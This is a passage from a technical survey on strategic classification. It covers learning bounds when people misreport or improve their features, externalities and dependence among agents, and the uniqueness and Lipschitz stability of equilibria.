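Accepting everyone is a poor strategy if mistakes count from the start. In online learning, agents arrive one at a time, possibly in the worst order, and the learner tries to make few mistakes in total. Let D be the Littlestone dimension, the online counterpart of the VC dimension, and suppose that some rule in the class makes no mistakes. Cohen and colleagues give a method that makes at most about D log Δ mistakes when the learner sees each agent's true features before choosing a rule. If the learner has to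 choose first, in some cases every deterministic method makes at least D(Δ − 1) mistakes. In the simplest case, one agent can make Δ different reports and only one of them should be accepted. A learner that accepts a wrong report learns only that this report was wrong, so it may have to try nearly all of them.

When the out-degree Δ is infinite, even a few agents can depend on a rule's decisions at infinitely many points, so the counting argument gives no bound. This allows the infinite effective dimension that Filmus and colleagues found on a line, where even a short interval contains infinitely many reports. But the effective dimension can also be finite. For example, customers who can report any balance below their own have infinitely many options, yet their effective class has VC dimension 1. With infinite Δ, a bound has to come from the structure of the rules and the costs.

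### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are the most important case. Suppose a model accepts x when ⟨ω, x⟩ + b ≥ 0, and that the cost of a change depends only on the change, not on who makes it. Suppose also that the cost is a norm, such as the distance moved. Let q(ω) be the most that one unit of cost can raise the score. An agent who values acceptance at r will pay up to r for it, so the model accepts the agent when

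⟨ω, x⟩ + b + r·q(ω) ≥ 0.

If all agents share the same r, the effective classifier is another linear classifier with a lower threshold. The effective class then contains only linear classifiers, whose VC dimension with d features is d + 1. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* proves that the strategic VC dimension is still exactly d + 1 when r varies, for any bounded set of preferences, even though r then acts like an additional feature, which would suggest d + 2. Each independent direction in which agents can change their features at no cost lowers the dimension by one. With ten features, for example, the dimension is 11, or 8 if agents can alter three of the features at no cost.

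When each agent has its own cost function, the strategic VC dimension can instead be infinite, and the same paper constructs a case with only two features. All n agents have the same true features, at the centre of a circle. The construction places 2ⁿ points on the circle, one for each subset of the agents, with no two opposite each other. Under its cost function, agent i can reach exactly the polygon whose corners are the points for subsets that include i, together with their mirror images through the centre. For any subset, a straight line can separate its point from all the other points and their mirror images. The model that accepts only the side containing the subset's point accepts exactly the agents in that subset, because only their polygons cross the line. The class can therefore produce all 2ⁿ combinations of decisions, and the construction works for every n.

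In this example, each agent's cost is an ordinary norm, and the learner knows the cost function of every agent in its sample. The costs of future agents can still differ in too many ways for a useful generalisation bound. Such a bound needs an assumption that limits this variety, for example that all agents share the same cost function.

Hardt and colleagues assumed separable costs, meaning that changing x into x′ costs max(c₂(x′) − c₁(x), 0), where c₁ depends only on the true features and c₂ only on the report. Coaching at a fixed price per point is an example, provided that lowering a score is free. With such costs, the sets of reports that are worth their cost to different agents are nested inside one another. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* uses this to prove that the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any class of rules, as long as no agent is indifferent between acceptance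 and rejection. It is at most 1 if all agents value acceptance equally.

But the paper criticises the assumption of separable costs as unrealistic, because it implies that for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other is free in at least one direction. For example, if one student averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and another averages 95 in mathematics and 80 in literature, at least one of them could imitate the other at no cost.

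For other shapes of rule, Filmus and colleagues count the parameters needed to write down the rules and the permitted moves. A linear rule over d features needs d + 1 parameters. Their general theorem guarantees a finite sample size that depends on this count, but it gives no explicit constants, so a learner cannot use it to calculate how many agents to sample. They obtain explicit bounds when the formulas that define the rules and moves use no quantifier except "there exists". An agent's response introduces such a quantifier, since the agent is accepted if there exists an accepted report within its reach.

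*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* proves that minimising the strategic empirical risk is NP-hard when preferences are unrestricted, even for linear classifiers with shared costs. The problem becomes tractable if every agent who should be rejected wants acceptance more than every agent who should be accepted.

### Rules that remove the reason to misreport

A learner can also restrict itself to rules under which no agent gains by misreporting. Zhang and Conitzer call a rule f incentive compatible if f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x → x′. Such a rule accepts an agent's true features if it accepts at least one report that the agent could make. Agents then have no reason to misreport, so f̂ = f and the strategic risk equals the ordinary risk. The incentive-compatible rules in H belong to both H and Ĥ, so their VC dimension is no larger than that of either class.

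This restriction can make learning possible even when H contains every possible rule. Suppose that a chain of arrows leads from x to x′. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts x′ must then accept every feature along the chain, including x, so it can never accept x′ and reject x. A set of features on which incentive-compatible rules produce every combination of decisions therefore cannot contain two features linked by a chain. Conversely, suppose that no chain links any two features in a set. For any subset of it, the rule that accepts all features with a chain leading to the subset is incentive compatible, and within the set it accepts exactly that subset. Zhang and Conitzer call the size of the largest such set the intrinsic VC dimension of the graph. A sample of order

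(intrinsic VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to find a nearly optimal incentive-compatible rule, whatever class the learner starts with. By contrast, when a learner predicted birthdays from identity numbers with a class of all possible rules, no such guarantee was possible.

How useful the bound is depends on the graph. For customers who can under-report their savings, the intrinsic dimension is 1, since the richer of any two customers can imitate the other. Suppose instead that applicants have two test scores, each a whole number from 0 to 10, and can under-report either. One applicant can imitate another only if the first scores at least as high on both tests. The largest set in which nobody can imitate anybody else has 11 members, for example (0, 10), (1, 9), ..., (10, 0), so the intrinsic dimension is 11. If the scores can be any real numbers, the intrinsic dimension is infinite.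 If agents cannot misreport at all, it is the number of possible features, and the bound adds nothing new.

The restriction can reduce accuracy unless the graph is transitive, meaning that x₁ → x₂ and x₂ → x₃ together imply x₁ → x₃. Zhang and Conitzer prove that the effective classifier of every rule is incentive compatible exactly when the graph is transitive. With a transitive graph, the learner could publish f̂ instead of f and get the same decisions without misreporting. This is a version of the revelation principle in economics. The bound in terms of the intrinsic dimension then also covers incentive-aware empirical risk minimisation over any class.

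Under-reporting savings is transitive, but many realistic responses are not. If students can raise their scores by anything less than 20 points, a student can go from 60 to 75 or from 75 to 90, but not from 60 to 90. Faking certificates is not transitive either, and requiring incentive compatibility there greatly reduces accuracy. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts the basic certificate must also accept applicants without one, and one that accepts the advanced certificate must accept everybody. The best incentive-compatible rules have a strategic risk of 0.5, while "advanced only" has a strategic risk of zero.

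Lechner and Urner give a more extreme example in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*. Each agent's feature is a whole number, and the agent can report that number or either adjacent one. An incentive-compatible rule that accepts one number must also accept the adjacent numbers, then the numbers adjacent to those, and so on, so it accepts either everybody or nobody. These two rules are very easy to learn, but if half the agents are qualified, each is wrong half the time.

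Discarding rules never lowers the best strategic risk achievable by a learner who moves first. Handina and Mazumdar (2024) show in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* that a learner with fewer rules to choose from can do better when the learner and the other side choose simultaneously and end up at a Nash equilibrium.

Lechner and Urner propose a compromise that penalises misreporting instead of forbidding it. Their loss is 1 if the rule misclassifies an agent's true features, or if it rejects those features but would accept another report the agent could make. The rule therefore errs if a qualified applicant has to misreport to get in. They prove that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable under this loss, even with an infinite out-degree, although the learner may have to output a rule outside the class.

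The new loss is never smaller than the strategic loss, so a rule with a low average new loss also has a low strategic risk, but such a rule may not exist. The new loss is also never smaller than the ordinary loss, and each of the eight certificate rules has an error of at least 0.5 in one column of the table. Every rule therefore has an average new loss of at least 0.5, and minimising this loss gives no reason to prefer "advanced only".

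### Agents who truly improve

The bounds above assume fixed labels, which is reasonable when an agent fakes a certificate but not when a student studies harder and learns the material. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose features really change, so that the right decision depends on their features after the change.

Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, people with skill of at least 0.50 are qualified, and anyone can raise their test score by up to 0.10 to reach the cutoff. The error of a cutoff depends on whether a higher score reflects a real gain in skill.

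| Cutoff | Nobody responds | Agents fake a higher score | Agents truly improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

If agents truly improve, every cutoff from 0.50 to 0.60 has zero error. Every agent who is accepted is qualified by the time of the decision, and every agent who was qualified at the start can reach the cutoff. The effort this takes is not counted as an error in this model. A cutoff slightly below 0.50 is much worse, because some agents stop improving when they reach it and are still unqualified.

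The learner can exploit this by using the lowest qualified score in its sample as the cutoff. The cutoff is then at least 0.50, and it is at most 0.60 if any sampled score falls between 0.50 and 0.60. With 29 examples, the chance that none does is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. In ordinary learning, no finite sample would guarantee zero error. Attias and colleagues prove the same kind of result for linear classifiers through the origin when agents are spread evenly over a sphere and can improve by a fixed angle.

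In other cases true improvement makes learning harder, because the learner may not have the labels it needs to compute the loss. The label recorded for each agent is enough when agents only fake their reports, but if they truly improve, the learner needs the label at the point to which each agent would move, and that point may not be in the sample. The loss is still a fixed function of the agent's original features, so Hoeffding's inequality holds for each rule, but without those labels the learner cannot calculate the sample average in the inequality.

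Attias and colleagues use this to show that a finite VC dimension does not guarantee learnability. Features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each rule in the class accepts a union of two intervals. Everyone between 1/4 and 3/4 is qualified except at a single point b, which is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Agents in the range cannot move, while those outside can move anywhere. A finite sample almost surely misses b. If the learner accepts only a small part of the range, it rejects many qualified agents who cannot move. If it accepts a large part, it probably accepts b, and all the agents from outside may move there and be accepted while still unqualified. The expected error is at least 1/4, whatever the sample size. A similar example shows that a finite strategic VC dimension is not enough either.

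Both examples assume that agents who can reach several accepted points choose an unqualified one. If they chose at random, almost none would move to b. Attias and colleagues defend the assumption because it makes guarantees hold however agents choose, and note that it would also be accurate if unqualified points took less effort to reach.

A finite VC dimension is not necessary either. If everyone can move anywhere, the learner can accept a single point that it knows to be qualified, and everyone will improve to that point. This works for any class, with a sample of size (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

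The safest approach is to accept as few points as the data allow. Some classes, such as axis-aligned rectangles, always contain a smallest rule that accepts all the qualified examples. This rule accepts only points that the true rule also accepts, so anyone who moves to satisfy it ends up qualified. Attias and colleagues show that for such classes a sample of order (V + log(1/δ))/ε is enough, whatever improvements agents can make.

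Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, study a learner that must choose its rule from a class that contains the true rule. They show that the class is learnable for every pattern of improvement and every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite and every sample with at least one unqualified example has a smallest consistent rule. Unions of two intervals fail the second condition. If the qualified examples are at 0.3 and 0.7 and an unqualified one is at 0.1, the learner can always shrink the intervals around 0.3 and 0.7 further, so there is no smallest rule.

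On three real datasets and one synthetic one, Attias and colleagues found that models trained with a heavier penalty for wrongly accepting people often started with a higher error rate, but their error fell quickly as agents became able to improve more, in some cases to zero. Label noise makes it harder to be cautious, because an example labelled as qualified may be mislabelled. Sharma and Sun show that for linear classifiers, with limited noise and a well-behaved distribution of features, a learner can still match the lowest error that the noise allows, whereas ordinary learning can only come within ε of it.

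## Agents who affect one another: what counts as one independent sample

The bounds for known responses assume that each agent responds independently. But agents often share a market, an auditor or a fixed number of places, so one agent's report changes what the others gain or lose by theirs. A learner who knows the response can still compute the average loss and apply Hoeffding's inequality, but it is hard to decide which sample size n to use. Data from 10,000 agents who influence one another may contain much less information than data from 10,000 who don't.

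### Externalities

Hossain and colleagues give two main examples of externalities. In one, the price of the unread books rises as more parents buy them. The other involves audits by a university, which may not notice a few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class. If many make that claim, the university may check them all more closely, which makes exaggeration riskier for each.

In this model, an agent's utility is its gain from the score, minus the cost of changing its features, minus an externality for every other agent in the population. The learner knows the cost and externality functions.

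For audits, Hossain and colleagues calculate the externality between two agents by multiplying their squared exaggerations of each feature, adding up the products, and scaling the sum by β/(k − 1), where β sets the strength of the effect. An honest applicant, whose exaggeration is zero, loses nothing however much the others exaggerate. Crowding, however, hurts honest applicants too. Some countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in underpopulated areas. If many applicants move there to support their claim, rents rise, including for those who meant to stay. Hossain and colleagues model crowding with an externality that grows as two agents' reports become more similar, whether or not the reports are true.

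### How one agent's report comes to depend on another's true features

Take two applicants with a single feature between 0 and 1. Raising the report by m is worth m to an applicant and costs m², and the risk of an audit costs another 0.9m²M², where M is the other applicant's exaggeration. The best response is

m = 1 / (2 + 1.8M²).

If both applicants have a true value of 0.3, each exaggerates by about 0.43 and reports 0.73. If the second applicant's true value is instead 1, that applicant cannot exaggerate, so M = 0. The first applicant then faces no extra audit risk and reports 0.80. The first applicant's report therefore depends on the second applicant's true feature, even though the two true features are independent.

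Externalities do not always make agents' reports dependent. If both applicants were well below the limit of 1, each would exaggerate by 0.43 whatever their true values, and their reports would remain independent. Under the crowding externality, by contrast, an agent's best report depends directly on where the others' reports lie, and so on the others' true features.

The learner therefore cannot treat losses within a population as independent without checking how the agents are linked.

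### Counting populations

Hossain and colleagues draw each population separately: first its size k, then k agents from the distribution D. For a fixed model, the average loss of a population depends only on that population's size, features and labels, provided that the agents have just one equilibrium to settle into. The n population averages are therefore independent. If each agent's loss is between 0 and 1, so is each average, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

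√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of populations.

Suppose the learner has 50 independent populations of 200 agents each. If it wrongly treats all 10,000 agents as independent, it gets a 95% margin of 0.014. The correct margin, based on 50 independent samples, is 0.19, which is √200, or about 14, times as large.

The smaller margin can be badly wrong. Suppose that in each population there is a 50% chance that someone publishes a guide to the model just before the deadline. If that happens, everyone manipulates and the model gets 40 of the 200 decisions wrong; otherwise it gets none wrong. Each population's average loss is therefore either 0.2 or 0, with a mean of 0.1, which is the model's risk, and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 50 populations, the standard error (the typical distance between the empirical risk and the risk) is 0.1/√50, or about 0.014.

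A learner who treats all the agents as independent sees 10,000 decisions with an error rate of about 0.1 and calculates a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.003. The usual 95% interval, ±0.006, then contains the true risk only if the guide came out in 24, 25 or 26 of the 50 populations, which happens about a third of the time. An interval with the more cautious Hoeffding margin of 0.014 contains the true risk only about 68% of the time. The 10,000 decisions estimate the risk about as precisely as 450 independent ones would.

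Making the populations larger does not reduce the true standard error. With 2,000 agents in each population and the same error rates, it is still 0.014, while the naive figure falls below 0.001.

The margin of 0.19 is much wider than this example requires, because it must also cover worse cases. If a guide made the model wrong about everybody, each population's average would be 1 or 0, and the standard error would be 0.07.

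The learner also has to define each population so that it includes everyone who affects any of its members. If the 50 populations are schools in five cities, and parents in each city buy from the same booksellers, there are only five independent units. The margin is then 0.61, so the learner can conclude very little.

### When a large population averages out

Counting only populations is safe but often wasteful. If each agent has little effect on the others, the average loss of a large population should be nearly the same from one population to the next. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality makes this precise. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, state it for any function f of independent inputs. If replacing input i, with the others unchanged, can alter f by at most cᵢ, then

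P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²).

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case where f is an average of k losses between 0 and 1, so each cᵢ is 1/k.

Here the inputs are the agents' true features and labels, which are independent even though the reports are not, and f is the population's average loss at equilibrium. Suppose that replacing one agent changes this average by at most C/k. The sum of the squares is then C²/k, and

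P(|average loss − its expected value| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2kt² / C²).

If C is constant, the average therefore concentrates as k grows. Replacing an agent can change the loss on that agent by up to 1, so it can change the losses on all the others by at most C − 1 in total. With n populations of equal size, the margin for the overall average is C√(ln(2/δ) / (2nk)). For 50 populations of 200 and C = 3, this is 0.041. This margin is smaller than the one obtained by counting each population as one sample whenever C is less than √k, which is about 14 here.

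What C is depends on how agents affect each other:

- *A fixed number of places.* If applicants' reports stay the same and the university admits the top 50, replacing one applicant pushes at most one other person in or out, so C = 2.
- *Audits.* In the example above, extended to 200 applicants who each exaggerate by 0.43, replacing one of them with somebody whose true value is 1 raises each of the other 199 reports by about 0.0002. That adds up to roughly 0.05, and the total is about the same in a larger population because the externality is scaled by 1/(k − 1).
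- *Imitation.* Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, study applicants who expect similar people to receive similar decisions and therefore copy accepted peers. If no accepted applicant has more than m others close enough to copy them, and nobody copies the copiers, replacing one applicant affects at most 2m others: those who were copying the old one and those who can copy the new one. C is then at most 2m + 1. If everyone can copy the same person, it can be as large as k.

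In experiments on synthetic data, Hossain and colleagues found that a classifier trained on truthful reports performed better against strategic agents in larger populations. They suggest that each agent's influence on the total externality shrinks as the population grows, which makes the externality that everyone faces more stable. They leave open how far equilibrium reports move from the truth in large populations.

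### A price that one applicant can change

A market can make C grow in proportion to k. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri et al., 2025) studies features that agents buy from sellers, such as preparation courses for a test. The classifier creates demand for these features, and the sellers set prices to maximise revenue. Once prices are fixed, each agent's purchase depends only on its own features and budget, but the prices depend on every agent's demand.

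Suppose 201 applicants each need one course to be accepted, and each has a budget of either 1 or 2. At a price of 1 everybody buys, so revenue is 201. At a price of 2 only the richer applicants buy. If there are 101 of them, the higher price brings in 202, so the seller chooses it and the 100 poorer applicants are rejected. Replacing one richer applicant with a poorer one reverses the decisions on all 100. The higher price would then bring in only 200, so the seller charges 1 and everybody is accepted.

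McDiarmid's inequality considers the worst case, but the bad bound here isn't due only to rare cases. If each applicant is equally likely to have either budget, the richer applicants are in the majority exactly half the time, so the price is 2 in half of all populations and 1 in the other half. The same is true for any larger odd number of applicants. If only the richer applicants are qualified, the model makes no errors at the high price and is wrong about roughly half of the applicants at the low one. The average loss therefore does not converge to a single value as the number of applicants grows, even though features, budgets and labels are all independent across applicants. The price has the same effect as the published guide, but the agents' own demand determines the price.

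Sommer and colleagues saw similar jumps in their simulations. In one, slightly raising the classifier's threshold increased its accuracy from about 50% to about 95%, because the price then depended on the budget of a qualified applicant instead of an unqualified one. On census data with simulated markets, their method did worse than a simpler one when budgets were fairly equal, even though its training accuracy was high. They suspect that it overfitted to the market it observed, which is a natural risk when the training data contain many buyers but only one market.

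### Variation in population size

The number of agents is another quantity that a population has only one of. Suppose a model's expected error is 0.05 in populations of 100 and 0.15 in populations of 300, because externalities are stronger in larger groups, and that both sizes are equally likely. The risk, averaged over populations, is 0.10. The gap between one population's average loss and this risk has two parts:

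(average loss − expected loss for a population of that size) + (expected loss for that size − risk).

McDiarmid's inequality bounds the first part, which shrinks as populations grow. The second part is either +0.05 or −0.05, depending only on which size the learner drew. Over 50 populations it contributes a standard error of 0.05/√50, or about 0.007, which can be reduced only by sampling more populations, rather than more agents within each.

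The learner can bound the two parts separately, allowing each a 2.5% chance of failure. Suppose it has 25 populations of each size, C = 3, and it knows that the expected loss varies with size by at most 0.1. The margins are then 0.051 and 0.021, which sum to 0.072, still well below 0.19.

A university with a single cohort of 10,000 applicants has only one sample (n = 1) if it counts populations, which gives a useless margin of 1.36. With C = 3, McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of 0.041, but only for the expected loss in cohorts of exactly 10,000. The university cannot tell from these data what would happen with 5,000 applicants, or in a year with a published guide if this year had none. To predict those outcomes, it needs data from other cohorts or has to rely on its model of how agents respond.

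### Bounds for data linked by a graph

So far, agents have either belonged to the same population or been independent. Statisticians also have bounds for finer patterns of dependence. In a dependency graph, each data point is a vertex, and any two groups of points with no edge between them are independent. Zhang and Amini give a version of Hoeffding's inequality by Svante Janson for such data. For the average of N losses between 0 and 1, it is

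P(average − its expected value ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε² / χ).

Here χ is the graph's fractional chromatic number. It is at most the number of colours needed to give linked vertices different colours, which is at most one more than the largest number of links at any vertex. Points of the same colour are independent, so the proof splits the sum by colour, applies the usual argument to each group and combines the results. In effect, this reduces the sample size from N to N/χ. A similar loss appears in Zhang and Amini's bounds for a whole class of models, where the margin grows by a factor of √χ.

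If everyone in a population of k may depend on everyone else, each agent in it needs its own colour and χ = k. With n populations, N/χ = nk/k = n, so Janson's inequality gives the same margin as counting each population as one sample. The margin is better if dependence is local. Suppose the agents in each population stand in a line and each report depends on the true features of that agent and its immediate neighbours. The reports of agents at least three places apart then depend on no features in common, so three colours are enough.

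At an equilibrium, however, influence usually travels further. An agent responds to its neighbour's report, which depends on the next agent's report, and so on to the end of the line. The dependency graph then links all the agents, even if an agent ten places away makes almost no difference. As Zhang and Amini point out, it is often easier to establish whether two agents are linked than how strongly. But because the graph records only whether they are linked, the bound treats weak links as if they were strong.

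Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, use the strength instead. One of their motivating examples is a national study of American adolescents that asked students to name up to ten friends. They define the influence of one data point on another as the largest change in the second one's probability distribution when the first changes and all the rest stay fixed. Dobrushin's condition requires that the total influence on any one point is at most some θ < 1. The average of N losses then satisfies

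P(|average − its expected value| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−(1 − θ)Nε² / 2).

For a fixed θ, this is the ordinary bound with a worse constant, even if every point influences every other. The limit of 1 on total influence matters because some data only slightly above it are extremely dependent.

In a game, this condition is harder to check than a limit on C. It concerns the joint distribution of the agents' data after they respond. That distribution changes with the model, so the learner would have to check the condition for every model it considers. McDiarmid's inequality is applied to the agents' true features, which are independent by assumption whatever the model, although C may still depend on the model.

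For 50 populations of 200 agents, the different assumptions lead to these margins at 95% confidence:

| Assumption about the agents | Margin |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 are independent | 0.014 |
| Each report depends only on the agent and its immediate neighbours in a line | 0.024 |
| Total influence on any agent is at most 0.5 (Dobrushin) | 0.038 |
| Replacing one agent changes its population's total loss by at most 3 | 0.041 |
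| Only whole populations are independent | 0.19 |

### Classifiers that link agents

In the examples so far, agents affect each other's costs or compete for places. A classifier can also link agents by using one person's features to score another. *Strategic Classification with Graph Neural Networks* (Eilat, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2022) mentions Lenddo, a company that used applicants' social connections to assess their credit. The paper studies graph neural networks, which score each person by a weighted combination of their own features and those of their neighbours in a network. Hossain and colleagues note that in their own model, by contrast, the decision on an agent depends only on that agent's report.

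Links of this kind have two opposite effects on manipulation. An agent has less control over its own score, because part of that score comes from its neighbours. But when the neighbours improve their features, the agent's score goes up even if it changes nothing. Eilat and colleagues call agents who get accepted this way hitchhikers.

They model the response as a series of rounds in which each agent reacts to the previous round's reports. Each agent moves at most once, so the process always ends, but one move can set off as many further rounds as there are agents. To see what this means for sampling, suppose the agents form a chain. The classifier scores the first agent by its own feature and every later agent by the average of its own feature and its predecessor's, and it accepts scores of at least 0. Each agent can raise its feature by up to 1 and does so only if that gets it accepted.

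Let every agent have a true feature of −0.6. The first agent raises its feature by 0.6 to reach 0. Each later agent in turn then needs to raise its own feature by only 0.6, so the classifier accepts the whole chain. Now change the first agent's true feature to −1.2. It cannot reach 0, so it doesn't move. The second agent would need to rise by 1.8, and each later agent by 1.2, so nobody moves and the classifier rejects everyone. Changing one agent's true feature therefore changes the outcome for the whole chain, however long it is. C equals k, and each chain counts as one sample.

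Eilat and colleagues found on synthetic data that the more a classifier relied on the network, the narrower the range of thresholds that gave near-optimal accuracy. They take this as a hint that such classifiers may need more data, but they do not prove a generalisation bound.

They also tested their method on three citation networks with simulated responses, training on one part of each network and testing on a part that the training data could not influence. On PubMed, a classifier that ignored strategic behaviour was right 19% of the time, and one trained to anticipate it was right 82% of the time. On Cora, the figures were 53% and 78%. The standard errors are all below half a percentage point, but they come from repeating the training with five random starting points, so they measure only how much the result depends on the starting point. Estimating how much accuracy varies from one network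 to another would take a sample of separate networks.

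## When the equilibrium is unique and moves smoothly with the model

We can count each population as one sample only if it has one definite loss under a given model. In the earlier example of the unread books, each of the two families pays 2.5 if both buy, and there are two equilibria, each with exactly one buyer. Suppose only the first family's child is qualified. The university makes no mistakes if the first family buys and two if the second does, so the average loss is either 0 or 1, although the features, labels and model are the same. Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to be a fixed function of the data, which it isn't unless something determines which equilibrium occurs.

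Hossain and colleagues define the optimal classifier using the loss at the worst equilibrium, which is 1 for these two families. The loss is then well defined, but the learner would have to find every equilibrium of every sampled population, and the worst loss can change abruptly with the model. They avoid both problems by giving conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. If that equilibrium also moves gradually as ω changes, a finite cover can replace the whole class of models, as in ordinary learning.

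### The utility and the three conditions

Agent i has true features xᵢ and reports xᵢ′, with every feature between 0 and 1. Its utility is

gᵢ⟨ω, xᵢ′⟩ − c(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − Σ t(xᵢ, xᵢ′, xⱼ, xⱼ′),

where the sum runs over all the other agents j. The three terms are the gain from the score, the cost and the total externality, and gᵢ is the value of one extra point to agent i, which may depend on its true features.

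Each extra point of score is worth the same to an agent, whatever the agent's current score. This reasonably describes borrowers whose interest rate falls steadily as their score rises, but it is less suitable for applicants who only care about reaching a cutoff. Their reports can jump when the cutoff moves slightly, as in the earlier threshold example, and the conditions below do not prevent this.

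Hossain and colleagues impose three conditions:

- *Squared-distance cost.* Changing xᵢ into xᵢ′ costs α‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖².
- *Pairwise symmetry.* Agent i suffers exactly as much from agent j as agent j does from agent i.
- *Convex total externality.* The total externality on each agent is a smooth, convex function of everybody's reports. Convexity means that halfway between two sets of reports, the externality is at most the average of its values at the two.

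In one of their examples, a bank tightens its checks on everybody as loan applicants manipulate their features more. The externality between two applicants is the square of the sum of the distances they have moved their features.

### One function for all the agents

Symmetry makes it possible to describe the incentives of all k agents with a single potential function:

Φ = Σ gᵢ⟨ω, xᵢ′⟩ − Σ α‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² − Σ t(xᵢ, xᵢ′, xⱼ, xⱼ′).

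The first two sums run over agents, and the last runs over pairs, counting each pair once. If only agent i changes its report, its gain and cost change by the same amounts in Φ as in its utility. Only the k − 1 pair terms that include agent i change, and their total changes by as much as the total externality on agent i. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in the agent's utility. Without symmetry this would fail, because one term per pair could not represent both the externality of j on i and that of i on j.

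Besides externalities between pairs of agents, Hossain and colleagues allow one that depends on all reports at once and affects everybody equally, as pollution does. This externality enters Φ once.

The agents' total utility differs from the potential because it counts every pair twice. Take two agents with one feature each, and write uᵢ = xᵢ′ − xᵢ for agent i's shift. Let α = 1, let each unit of shift gain an agent 0.6 through the score, and let the externality be 0.5(u₁ + u₂)². If both shift by u, the potential is 1.2u − 4u², which is largest at u = 0.15. Their total utility is 1.2u − 6u², which is largest at u = 0.1. At equilibrium, both exaggerate more than is best for them jointly, because each ignores the harm it does to the other.

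Uniqueness follows from the strict concavity of Φ. The pair sum in Φ is convex because it is half the sum of the total externalities on all agents, which are each convex and together count every pair twice. The cost is strictly convex and the gain is linear, so Φ is strictly concave. This means that its value halfway between two different sets of reports is above the average of its values at the two. If two different sets of reports both maximised Φ, the point halfway between them would have a higher value, which is impossible. So Φ has exactly one maximiser.

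This maximiser is an equilibrium, because no change by a single agent can raise Φ. The converse, that every equilibrium maximises Φ, requires smoothness. Suppose two agents with true features of 0 report a and b, and their potential is min(a, b) − (a² + b²)/4. This function is strictly concave, with its maximum at a = b = 1. But it is also an equilibrium for both to report 0.3. An agent that reports more raises its cost without raising the minimum, and one that reports less lowers the minimum by more than it lowers its cost. The same holds for any common report between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many equilibria. This cannot happen when Φ is smooth and concave, because if no agent can improve Φ alone, no joint change can improve it either.

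A learner who knows the utilities can therefore find the equilibrium of a sampled population by maximising a concave function over a box, which standard software does efficiently.

### How far the equilibrium can move

The equilibrium Lipschitz constant η is the most that the reports can move per unit change in ω, and it follows from the curvature of Φ. Suppose Φ is strongly concave with modulus μ, so that every eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is at most −μ, and no gain gᵢ exceeds G in size. Let p be the equilibrium under ω and q the equilibrium under ω′, each a single vector of all k agents' reports.

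Because p maximises Φ under ω, the potential cannot initially rise when the reports move from p towards q. In the same way, the potential under ω′ cannot initially rise from q towards p. Adding the two statements gives

⟨∇Φ_ω(p) − ∇Φ_ω′(q), q − p⟩ ≤ 0.

The model appears only in the gain term, so replacing ω by ω′ changes agent i's part of the gradient by gᵢ(ω′ − ω). Moving this change to the right-hand side gives

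⟨∇Φ_ω(p) − ∇Φ_ω(q), q − p⟩ ≤ Σ gᵢ⟨ω′ − ω, qᵢ − pᵢ⟩.

By strong concavity, the left side is at least μ‖q − p‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most G√k × ‖ω′ − ω‖ × ‖q − p‖. Dividing by μ‖q − p‖ leaves

‖q − p‖ ≤ (G√k/μ) × ‖ω′ − ω‖.

So η is at most G√k/μ. Under the three conditions, μ is at least 2α, because the cost contributes 2α to the curvature and a convex externality cannot reduce it. For one agent with g = 1 and α = 2, the bound is 0.25, which matches the formula for a single agent's best response.

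The factor √k appears because η measures the combined movement of all the agents. The root-mean-square movement across agents is at most G/μ per unit change in ω, whatever the size of the population. This distinction matters when the sample size depends on η.

Hossain and colleagues give a longer proof of a similar lemma, but their printed constant uses the wrong eigenvalue. They divide by half the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. All the eigenvalues are negative, so the smallest is the furthest from zero and describes the direction in which Φ curves most sharply. But the equilibrium moves most easily in the direction where Φ curves least. Suppose two agents have α = 1, gains of 1 and 0, and an externality of 10(u₁ + u₂)². The curvatures are 42 when both shift together and 2 when they shift in opposite directions. Ignoring the minus sign, the printed formula gives η = 0.095, but the reports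 actually move by 0.35 per unit change in ω. The lemma is correct if the eigenvalue nearest zero is used instead, and its constant is then a little more than twice G√k/μ.

A Lipschitz equilibrium can still have kinks. If an agent with a true feature of 0.8 has α = 1 and g = 1, it reports 0.8 + ω/2 until ω reaches 0.4, and 1 for any larger ω. Hossain and colleagues show that the equilibrium has a derivative with respect to ω except possibly at points like ω = 0.4, where a report has just reached a limit but would be the same without it. The learner can therefore train the model by gradient descent, although the training loss is generally not convex and the method may stop at a poor model.

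### Strict concavity is not enough

Many plausible externalities are not convex, so Hossain and colleagues offer a weaker condition, 1′, as an alternative to the first and third. It requires only that the sum of all costs and all pairwise externalities be smooth and strictly convex. Φ is then strictly concave and the equilibrium is unique, but their Lipschitz lemma no longer follows.

A single agent is enough to show this. If its cost is u⁴ instead of a squared distance, it maximises ωu − u⁴, which gives u = (ω/4)^(1/3). The agent doesn't shift at ω = 0, but at ω = 0.000004 it shifts by 0.01, which is 2,500 times the change in ω. This ratio grows without limit as ω approaches zero, so no finite η exists, even though the cost is smooth and strictly convex. The proof of the lemma assumes that a strictly concave function has only negative eigenvalues, but the second derivative of −u⁴ is zero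 at u = 0.

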